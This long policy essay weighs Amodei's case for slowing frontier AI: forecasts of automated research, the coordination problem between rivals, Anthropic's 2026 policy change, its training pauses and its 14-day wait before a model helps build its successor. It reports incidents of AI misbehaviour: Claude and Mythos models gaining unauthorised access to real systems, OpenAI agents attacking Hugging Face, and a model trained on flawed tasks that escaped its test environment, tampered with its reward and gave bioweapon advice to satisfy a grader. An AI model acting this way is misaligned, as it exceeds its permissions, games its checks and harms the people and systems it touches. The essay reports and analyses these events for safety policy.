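Fist and Khan accept that AI is taking over research tasks. They cite a simple METR forecast in which AI does over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. But they write that the effect on the speed of AI progress "is still unclear". Anthropic's own tests suggested that its recent Mythos models had set a new, steeper trend, while an independent index from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

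The index does not refute Amodei, because in August it could include few models affected by a change that began that summer. But it does mean that when he wrote, the evidence for a dramatic acceleration came largely from companies with an interest in the answer.

There are several reasons why automated research might speed up progress less than the number of automated tasks suggests:

- **Computing power.** Researchers need chips to run experiments. A company with a million AI researchers and the same data centres would have many more ideas to test but no more chips to test them on.
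- **Experiments that must run in order.** In the usual model of runaway self-improvement, the outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to extra research. Epoch AI adds a third factor, which is how quickly better technology lets more research run in parallel. If one experiment cannot start until another ends, extra researchers help less.
- **Data.** Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that some people expect a host of challenges to delay forecasts of a takeoff within a year. Fist and Khan add that progress in areas where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier tasks.

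In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the blogger Nathan Lambert argues that AI self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff, a sudden and very rapid rise in capabilities.

These objections would weaken Amodei's case for urgency but not defeat his argument, which depends on the gap between capabilities and safety. Progress at the present rate could still outpace safety work, and even very fast progress would be less dangerous if safety research sped up just as much. Fist and Khan also think a more dramatic acceleration becomes more likely as companies approach full automation. They cannot rule out weekly or even daily jumps as large as the one that came with Claude Mythos.

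Many disagreements about slowing down are disagreements about this forecast. In August, Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that opponents of the employees' open letter want AI to go fast, but that their idea of fast is "not all that fast". Someone who expects AI to transform the economy over several decades has little reason to want an extra year, but that year looks much more valuable to someone who expects AI to take over its own development by 2028.

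### Would a year or two be used for safety, and would it be enough?

Amodei writes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk if "we used that time to advance alignment". A slowdown does not guarantee this, because a company that has to wait before training its next model could move its researchers to advertising, new products or cheaper ways to run existing models instead of alignment.

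Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, doubts that the industry should be left to make that choice. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race while it prepared to sell shares to the public. In his view, technology follows money unless regulation changes the incentives. Amodei himself told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026), which makes it hard for him to ask the public to trust the same industry with the extra time.

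Part of his answer is to embed outside evaluators, who could report whether a developer was meeting its safety commitments. This would not require the developer to spend a given amount on safety research. Fist and Khan come closer to such a requirement by proposing that government give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work if AI research crosses a danger threshold. Some of those resources would go to safety and to defences against misuse, and some to spreading the benefits of existing AI, which may be good for society but does not advance alignment.

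There is some evidence that AI could help researchers get more out of the extra time. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may one day face the same problem with systems more capable than themselves. Scores ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the performance of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

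If every safety problem were like this one, a year might be enough for an enormous amount of research. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Many alignment problems have no reliable score, and the incident at OpenAI showed what agents may do when they prioritize the score over the task. Researchers who use AI for safety work will have to check that it has solved the problem and not just satisfied the test.

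A year or two may be too short, even if the time is used well. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI far more capable than people, even if AI speeds up their work.

Some of this disagreement comes from different goals for how far to reduce the risk. In September, Amodei claimed that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" it. In November, he made the much stronger claim that the right choices could make the risks "very small". If the extra time cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 5%, to take made-up numbers, his September claim would be right, but few people would call the remaining 5% very small. An extra year or two is more plausible as a way to greatly reduce the risk than as a way to make it very small.

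### The cost of delayed benefits

Amodei hopes AI will bring major medical advances, which slower development could delay. In November 2025 he told CBS News about a "compressed 21st century", in which AI working with the best scientists might achieve a century of medical progress in five or ten years. He has said that AI could help cure most cancers, prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan.

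As a rough calculation, suppose that AI medicine would prevent 30 million deaths a year and that a one-year slowdown would delay all of it by a year. The slowdown would then lead to 30 million deaths. To prevent as many expected deaths, it would have to lower the probability of a catastrophe that killed all eight billion or so people alive today by just under 0.4 percentage points. For a catastrophe that killed 100 million people, it would have to lower the probability by 30 percentage points.

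The case for accepting a delay depends heavily on how bad the worst outcomes are. A botnet that caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would be a disaster, but preventing it would not justify delaying cures on that scale by a year. Amodei's argument also requires the larger dangers he expects to follow. People who think those dangers are remote can accept everything he says about cyberattacks and still reasonably oppose a slowdown.

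The calculation probably overstates the harm of slowing down, because slower progress in frontier AI need not delay every cure by the same amount. Scientists are still learning to use the models they already have, and new drugs must go through trials. Favaro and Clark note that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use", although they think it might make trials more productive. If trials are holding a treatment back, getting a better model a year later may delay that treatment by much less than a year.

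Fist and Khan go further and argue that limiting automated AI research need not slow innovation overall. Companies could use the same people and chips to spread existing AI and build specialised scientific tools, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. That would help most with treatments that today's AI can already help develop, and less with the compressed century Amodei has in mind, which begins only when AI can work alongside the best human scientists.

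Fist and Khan are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides, and they worry particularly about badly designed regulation. They cite, for example, a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also deprive the rest of the economy of computing power. But they think waiting is also risky, because a public alarmed by rapid AI progress might demand equally crude measures. They would rather have the government prepare now for a narrow slowdown that it may never need.

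## The claim that slowing alone only hands the lead to rivals

Even if a slowdown is worth the delay in cures, Amodei does not think a company or country can get the benefit by slowing down alone. He expects its rivals to carry on, so the danger would arrive at about the same time, but with a rival in the lead. This is his main reason for continuing to build frontier models while asking the whole industry to slow down.

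### The argument in the January essay

The fullest version is in the January essay, where Amodei calls the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". His argument has three premises:

1. Several companies and countries are able to build powerful AI.
2. If one of them slows down, the others will not.
3. It matters who gets there first, because some developers are more careful than others and some governments would use AI to repress people.

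If all three are true, whoever slows down alone gives up influence over the outcome and hardly delays the danger.

Amodei supports the first premise by arguing that the method is simple. He writes that it almost emerges by itself given enough data and computing power, and that its discovery was probably inevitable once humanity had invented the transistor. A simple method is hard to keep secret, but governments can still restrict it if it needs something scarce, and frontier models need chips and money on a scale that very few companies have. Amodei himself relies on this when he argues for export controls.

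Amodei writes that if one company does not build powerful AI, others will do so "nearly as fast". He argues that even if every company in the democratic world stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would keep going, because AI has too much economic and military value for them to give up. He also sees no way to enforce a promise to stop.

The argument also assumes that whoever slows down would lose enough of their lead to matter, and that staying in the race does not make everyone else go faster. He does not defend either assumption in that passage.

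### One company, or one country

A company that slows down alone may lose ground to other companies, and a country that does so may lose ground to other countries. Amodei makes these two points together, but they support different conclusions.

Anthropic makes the company version of this claim in a statement quoted by Lawfare, which says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier "than to cede that ground" to others. Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, are subject to the same government, which could order all three to slow down. Amodei proposed something similar in January, when he called for a common legal framework to handle the race between companies in democracies. The company version therefore supports passing such a law, as well as Anthropic's decision to keep going until one exists.

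The claim is harder to escape when applied to countries, because no authority above the United States and China can make both slow down. It is an argument against American laws that would slow every American developer by more than the country's lead over China allows.

Fear of China does not explain why Anthropic itself cannot slow down. If Anthropic slowed alone, OpenAI and Google would continue, and the United States would lose at most the distance between Anthropic and the next American company. To justify its own pace, Anthropic needs to argue that a careless American company might take the lead, and the strength of that argument depends on how much safer Anthropic is than its nearest American rivals. The argument does not apply to a law that slows all American companies.

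### The policy change of February 2026

Anthropic once promised to slow down regardless of what its rivals did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, consisted of if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would apply matching safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level.

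Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributed the change to a "collective action problem", meaning that developers could achieve together what none could achieve alone. The old policy had aimed to make the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, but the company now wrote that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

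Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Any company might say this for commercial reasons, but in its policy Anthropic makes the stronger claim that pausing alone could leave the world less safe. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

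Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have little to do with rivals. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Washington had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards Anthropic expected to need. The announcement cites a report by the research organisation RAND that found protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

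The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that every developer of AI that can automate much of research make a strong argument that using or stealing its models would not make anyone, including teams backed by the most powerful states, much more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans ambitious security projects and thorough records of its development work, but it does not guarantee that it will meet the industry standard.

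The size of this retreat depends on how firm the old promise was. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee giving his own views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He accepts that it was easy to think the promise was binding. GovAI notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely still believe it broke its commitments.

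An escape clause makes the change less of a betrayal, but it also weakens the original promise, because a company that will pause only until its rivals' behaviour puts it at a disadvantage has not promised to pause alone.

Anthropic also added commitments that depend on its competitors, under which it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix on these commitments. But two developers can make the same promise and both keep it while racing, because each is waiting for evidence that the other is following the recommendations.

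### What a deal would require

Whether rivals can get out of this position depends on how they rank the possible outcomes. Suppose developers A and B can each slow down or race. The table shows how A might rank the four outcomes, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). B has the same preferences with the roles reversed.

| Outcome | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 2 | 3 | 4 |
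| A races, B slows down | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A slows down, B races | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the deadlock, each developer would rather both race than both slow down. No deal to slow down is possible, and better inspections would not help, because neither developer wants the slowdown that inspections would protect.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two rivals would each prefer that both slow down rather than both race, but each does better by racing no matter what the other does. They might sign a deal, but both would want to cheat, so the deal would need penalties as well as inspections.

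In the assurance game, each side wants to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races. Neither wants to cheat, but both can still race because each fears being the only one to slow down and they have no way to reassure each other.

Amodei's recent statements about China mostly fit the assurance game. He prefers a joint pause to a race, and a race to a unilateral pause. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the joint pause would have to be verifiable. In *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (EconoTimes, 2026), his main doubt about a joint halt is whether it would last, which is also a worry about assurance.

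Two of his other statements fit less well. Taken literally, his November remark that a pause was "undesirable" would make a pause, though not a milder slowdown, a case of deadlock. In January he wanted democracies to build AI more carefully while still moving fast enough to "comfortably beat the autocracies". Someone who wants to beat a rival may most want only the rival to slow down, as in the prisoner's dilemma. A Chinese official who read the January statement could reasonably doubt that Amodei wanted an equal bargain.

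Whether a company would rather slow down with its rivals or race while they wait may depend on who decides. Semafor notes that Amodei and Hassabis have both suggested that no single AI company can slow down without help from regulators. That sounds like an assurance game, in which each chief executive would slow down if he were sure the other would, but their shareholders might prefer to race while a competitor waits and take its customers. In the January essay, Amodei worried about a smaller case of this danger, a "prisoner's dilemma" in which companies save money by removing the filters that stop their models from helping to make biological weapons. A law with penalties would deal with both the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, whereas a promise between executives would deal only with the assurance game.

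Even in an assurance game, the more a developer would lose by slowing down alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will slow down too. Suppose, using made-up values, that developer A gives 100 points to both developers slowing down, 80 to racing while developer B slows down, 50 to both racing and 0 to slowing down alone. If the chance that B will slow down is *p*, A expects 100*p* points from slowing down and 80*p* + 50(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing down is better for A only if *p* is above about 71%. If slowing down alone is worth 40 points instead of 0, *p* only has to be above about 33%.

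A developer that expects to lose only a little by slowing down can go first, without waiting for the near-certainty it would want if it expected to lose everything.

### How much a delay costs

In January Amodei grouped stopping AI with "substantially slowing" it and rejected both, but a short delay affects a lead very differently from a permanent halt. A company that is three months ahead would still be ahead if it delayed its next model by two weeks.

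In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates what safety rules would cost the United States. He starts from an American advantage of about ten to one in computing power, which he considers equal to one to two years of progress. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test frontier models, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, and he allows $25 million for a large company to do similar work. That $25 million is at most a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion he expected OpenAI to spend on training its next major model.

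People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from staff, complexity and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. With 2% added to its costs, the United States could train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best, instead of 10 times.

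If each tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, the United States would lose only three to six days by falling from 10 to 9.8, because log₁₀(10/9.8) is about 0.009, or 0.9% of that period.

Alexander also argues that safety rules might lengthen the American lead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle into China. He thinks chip sales to China matter far more than safety rules, and cites a projection in which allowing those sales would cut the American advantage to about two to one.

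Alexander's estimate covers the fairly light rules under discussion in 2025, most of which would make companies test their models and disclose what they find. It does not cover a pause, or the wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed a year later, which is at least ten times as long as the delay in Alexander's example. Alexander accepts that rules could become strong enough to slow American AI substantially, in which case fear of China would be a relevant objection. His estimate refutes the argument that China is a reason to oppose any safety rule, but Amodei does not make that argument.

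Anthropic's experience also suggests that a company can show modest restraint and stay competitive. In the November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. It remains one of the leading developers. In its 2026 announcement, the company describes the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 as feasible at reasonable cost, but warns that the stricter ones needed for more capable models may not be.

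### Whether rivals would keep the same speed

If the leader slowed down, its competitors might slow too without deciding to, because they depend partly on it. They copy its methods and learn what is possible from its products, and some train their own models on its outputs (distillation). Alexander writes that most advances made in the United States or China quickly spread to the other country, sometimes by theft. Amodei accepts part of this when he says that being ahead "accelerates the field". EconoTimes lists limits on distillation among the measures he favours for slowing AI worldwide. Such limits would slow competitors only if they relied on stronger models.

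Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader, keeps up by copying it, and would move at half the leader's speed on its own. If the leader halts for a year, the follower spends the first six months catching up and the next six advancing the frontier at half speed. The frontier moves by three months' worth of progress instead of twelve, so the halt delays the danger by nine months, but it also leaves the follower three months ahead.

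In this example, slowing alone would hand over the lead, as Amodei says, but it would delay the danger by more than he claims. If the leader stopped for only two months, it would still be four months ahead.

A leader's pause slows its rivals less when they are close behind and do original research. OpenAI and Google could keep going without copying much from Anthropic, so a halt by Anthropic alone might delay the frontier very little. China's developers are further behind and have less computing power. Followers' dependence on leaders is therefore a stronger objection to Amodei's argument that a US slowdown would hand the lead to China than to his argument that a slowdown by one company would hand it to other companies.

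### Whether it matters who leads

For the company version of the claim, Amodei needs to show that Anthropic's nearest rivals would handle powerful AI worse than Anthropic. In the January essay he criticised some AI companies for "disturbing negligence" over models that sexualise children, and doubted that they would deal properly with AI that acts against human wishes. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all behaved well on this issue, but says this gives him little comfort about the larger dangers. Amodei's example shows that some developers are careless, but those developers would not take the lead if Anthropic slowed down.

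The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is more relevant evidence, since OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic. But one incident cannot show how much safer Anthropic is, or whether the difference is large enough to justify adding another fast developer to the race.

Amodei bases his claim about rival countries on what the Chinese Communist Party might do with powerful AI. He fears mass surveillance, propaganda and autonomous weapons, and writes that Chinese citizens are the most likely to suffer. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that "authoritarian" describes how a government treats its own people. It argues that a state's threat to other countries should be judged by whether it is aggressive. Mowshowitz adds that the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others is presumably the United States.

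In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei worries that if one country has the most powerful AI in the world, others may be unable to defend themselves at all, even where attack and defence would otherwise be balanced. A government's past restraint offers limited protection in that case, because it may never have had such an advantage before. A decisive lead would therefore be dangerous whether China or the United States held it. Amodei lists democracies with advanced AI among the actors he worries about, though below China.

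If developers cannot control what they build and AI takes over, it matters much less whether they were American or Chinese, or which company employed them. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if Anthropic leads and 40% if a rival does has a strong reason to keep Anthropic in the lead. Someone who puts the chances at 90% and 95% has much less reason to do so, and would gain far more from any step that might bring about a general slowdown. Much of the disagreement between Amodei and his more pessimistic critics comes from their different estimates of these probabilities.

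### The critics and the race to the top

Mowshowitz titled the section of his review on slowing down "Oh Well Back To Racing". He thinks the world is on a path likely to kill everyone, and he was dismayed that the head of the most safety-minded company could offer only a "slight moderation". He reads Amodei as committing himself to racing by declaring that others will go ahead regardless. He broadly agrees on this with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project.

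Mowshowitz also complained that Amodei did not even discuss building the capacity to slow down later. That was a fair criticism of the January essay, but Amodei has since answered much of it by proposing embedded evaluators, a legal waiting period and talks with China.

The complaint about fatalism has held up better. In an assurance game, a developer that believes its rivals will race has a reason to race, and by racing it gives them the same reason. In the January essay, Amodei called the idea that AI will inevitably lead to disaster "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". His own claim that a substantial slowdown is untenable could also be self-fulfilling, especially because he is one of the few people whose decisions affect whether it is true.

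Amodei responds to the charge of racing by pointing to the "race to the top", in which a company pulls its rivals towards safer practice. In a footnote to the November essay, he adds that a company can still do this when it is not in the lead, though less powerfully.

The best-documented success supports that footnote. By Anthropic's own assessment, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its 2023 safety policy, and some companies later introduced comparable filters against biological weapons. OpenAI had the strongest model in 2023, so Anthropic did not need to be in front to influence the others. Slowing down therefore seems less likely to end Anthropic's influence, provided it stays close enough to the lead that recruits and customers still want what it offers.

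Anthropic had also hoped that when a model reached a dangerous level of capability, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. It admits that this mostly did not happen, because the test results were too ambiguous.

Anthropic's example can also discourage commitments, reversing the race to the top. After Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Mowshowitz asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. If competitors copy Anthropic's good practices because these help it recruit, they can also cite its withdrawal when their own staff ask for a promise to pause.

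The training delay that Amodei disclosed in November gave rivals a chance to follow an example that required a greater sacrifice. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails. This is some support for Amodei's theory, but OpenAI gives up much less by endorsing rules that would bind every developer than by delaying a model of its own.

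## What Anthropic has slowed on its own

The training delay that Amodei disclosed on 30 November was one of several steps Anthropic took in 2026 without waiting for its rivals. Some delayed a model. Others moved staff to safety work or let outsiders inspect the company. Those steps don't slow development by themselves, but they affect how well Anthropic uses the time and whether anyone can check what it does.

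| When (2026) | What Anthropic did | Length or scale |
|---|---|---|
| April | Froze changes to the practice tasks it trains models on | About a month |
| After the July incidents | Paused training on higher-risk practice tasks | Several weeks |
| From September | Brought in outside evaluators | Continuing |
| By 30 November | Held back new frontier models from general release | Until its filters against misuse improve |
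| By 30 November | Limited its own staff's use of a frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened its controls |
| By 30 November | Moved technical staff to safety and security | Dozens, then over 100 more |
| November | Put off pre-training of its next models | At least six weeks, to January |
| From 30 November | Adopted a wait before new models help build their successors | 14 days |

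### The training pause of the summer

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking hacking tests without their usual safeguards, and a mistake in an outside tester's set-up had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

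On 31 August, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It paused outside groups' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards success, but only for the higher-risk tasks and unreleased models. During this pause, which lasted several weeks, engineers built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to break out. Most of the paused training had restarted by the end of August.

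Some coverage made the step sound larger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that the company had "paused training of unreleased models for several weeks", but did not mention that the pause was restricted to higher-risk tasks. OpenAI had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The LessWrong post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* described Anthropic's pause as probably costly, but smaller than OpenAI's.

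Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that, according to Anthropic, the company's guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own. That pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by then, so it had probably begun before Anthropic made the earlier statement.

Anthropic's freeze in April attracted less attention, but it is better evidence of what a company can do with extra time. By spring, Anthropic was producing practice tasks faster than its staff could vet them. Some tasks let a model earn its reward by cheating, and others were impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the tasks in use for these problems and reinstated them only after they were repaired.

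To find out how much such defects matter, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 flawed sets of tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. The researchers also ran the hacking simulations on the model from before this training and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none of those misbehaved to the same degree.

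This supports Amodei's claim that time makes AI safer, because Anthropic used a month to remove defects that make models dangerous. But it did not find them all in that month, and it suspects that the ones it missed contributed to the later July incidents. In some cases, its monitors had flagged a task, but a human reviewer had dismissed the warning as a false alarm.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the summer pauses at both companies were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". A commentator who posts on X as Roon asked the companies to act before a loss of control next time, rather than after one. Anthropic's next delay met Roon's request, since Amodei wrote that no incident had caused it, but it did not meet Adler's, because Anthropic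 alone chose when to start the delay and will choose when to end it.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators matter because of Adler's demand for verification. Amodei promised them in the September essay, and six days later Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic explained that ordinary outside testers examine a model from a distance, while embedded evaluators can watch it take shape during training, follow the decisions about building and releasing it, and talk directly to employees. They can also report incidents and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

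Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR and was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei calls this step voluntary and unilateral, which is true of the original promise, but by October Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

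METR published its first findings from this arrangement on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is stronger evidence of recursive self-improvement than the figures Anthropic published in June, because outsiders produced it and it concerns the speed of progress rather than the amount of code.

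Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, however. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose the redactions. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it withheld the material because publishing it could speed up other developers. That fits the case for pacing, because publishing a better way to automate research would speed everyone up. The redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets, and an outsider cannot tell which motive decided any particular redaction.

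Anthropic's own rule for independence is that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation. The company and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity for it. Unlike METR, a non-profit, Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth.

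### What Anthropic delayed in November

The announcement of 30 November covered three different delays, and several news reports ran them together.

The six-week delay concerns pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from a huge amount of text. Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next generation of models in November and now plans to start in January. After pre-training, the models would still have needed reinforcement learning and safety tests before reaching customers. Amodei wrote that the company would use the time to improve the models' alignment and to protect their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

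Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models it has already trained. It found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models, so it postponed some launches until the classifiers improve. It also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

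*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the pause in releases and the six-week delay in pre-training as a single six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the training delay correctly in the text, but its headline is about release. The headline of *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) is accurate, but it refers to the pause in releases, not the six-week delay. The difference matters because only the delay in pre-training postpones the creation of a more capable model.

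Amodei wrote that in recent months Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run the models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others were being moved, including several of the company's most senior leaders in capabilities research, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

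Anthropic had done something similar in the spring, when it assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Those moves were temporary, and by early summer most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. The autumn transfers go further because they are open-ended and take people away from building more capable models. They also partly address the worry that a company would use the time gained by a slowdown for something other than safety. Amodei credits the delay with helping the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although the count does not show how serious they were.

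### How long six weeks is

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" because, as Lotz reported, he thinks the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months ahead of one another. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

The effect on the danger itself seems much smaller. Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks his forecasting model understates this a little. This is probably because Anthropic delayed a training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods in December and use whatever they find in the models that start training in January.

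Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because they are measuring different things. Anthropic may lose much of its market position through the delay while barely changing when someone builds a dangerous model. For people who want a slowdown, that is a bad trade unless the safety work done in the six weeks is valuable or other companies follow.

### How the 14-day wait works

The new waiting period is aimed more directly at recursive self-improvement. When Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and has said the company may lengthen the wait.

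Amodei does not object to all use of AI in AI research. In a passage quoted by Häggström, he describes a spectrum of uses. One end is routine work that AI companies have given their models for years, such as writing code to filter data. The other end is "full RSI", in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

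A waiting period delays the use of each new model to build the next one. Without it, a company could use a new model to help build its successor within minutes of finishing it, and the intervals between generations might shrink from months to weeks to days. With a 14-day wait, a model and the successor it helps build must be at least 14 days apart, however good the models become. That allows at most 26 such generations a year. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. People would also have that time to test each model before it influenced the next one.

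Amodei suggests the 60 to 90 days for legislation. The table shows how much each wait would lengthen a development cycle, the time from one frontier model to the next, if developers could do no work on the next model during the wait.

| Cycle without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months (182 days) | 196 days (+8%) | 242 days (+33%) | 272 days (+49%) |
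| Two months (61 days) | 75 days (+23%) | 121 days (+98%) | 151 days (+148%) |
| Two weeks (14 days) | 28 days (+100%) | 74 days (+429%) | 104 days (+643%) |

When a new generation takes six months, the 14-day wait barely slows progress. If AI sped up research until a generation took only two weeks, the same wait would halve the rate of progress. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as self-improvement accelerates, which is when Amodei most wants a limit. The longer waits would already slow a six-month cycle by a third to a half.

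These figures are upper limits, because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If it lets them work at a fraction *r* of the speed they would reach with the new one, a wait of *W* days delays their work by *W* × (1 − *r*) days. METR's finding allows a rough estimate of *r* today. If AI help of every kind makes progress nearly twice as fast, researchers with no AI would work at slightly more than half speed, and researchers with the previous model would work faster than that. A 14-day wait would therefore delay Anthropic's work by less than seven days at present, or less than three if *r* were 0.8. The delay would be longer if each new model were a much bigger improvement on the last.

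The rule has gaps. It limits the number of steps but not their size, so a company could make larger improvements in each generation. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic decides which ones do, so a series of small upgrades might never trigger it. "Research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" is also hard to define at a company where Claude writes most of the code, since a repair to shared software may help both a safety team and a training run. METR's staff could check some of this from inside if Anthropic asked them to and published clear definitions.

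Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout a period of runaway improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He calls the delay "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the technique, but wants a longer wait.

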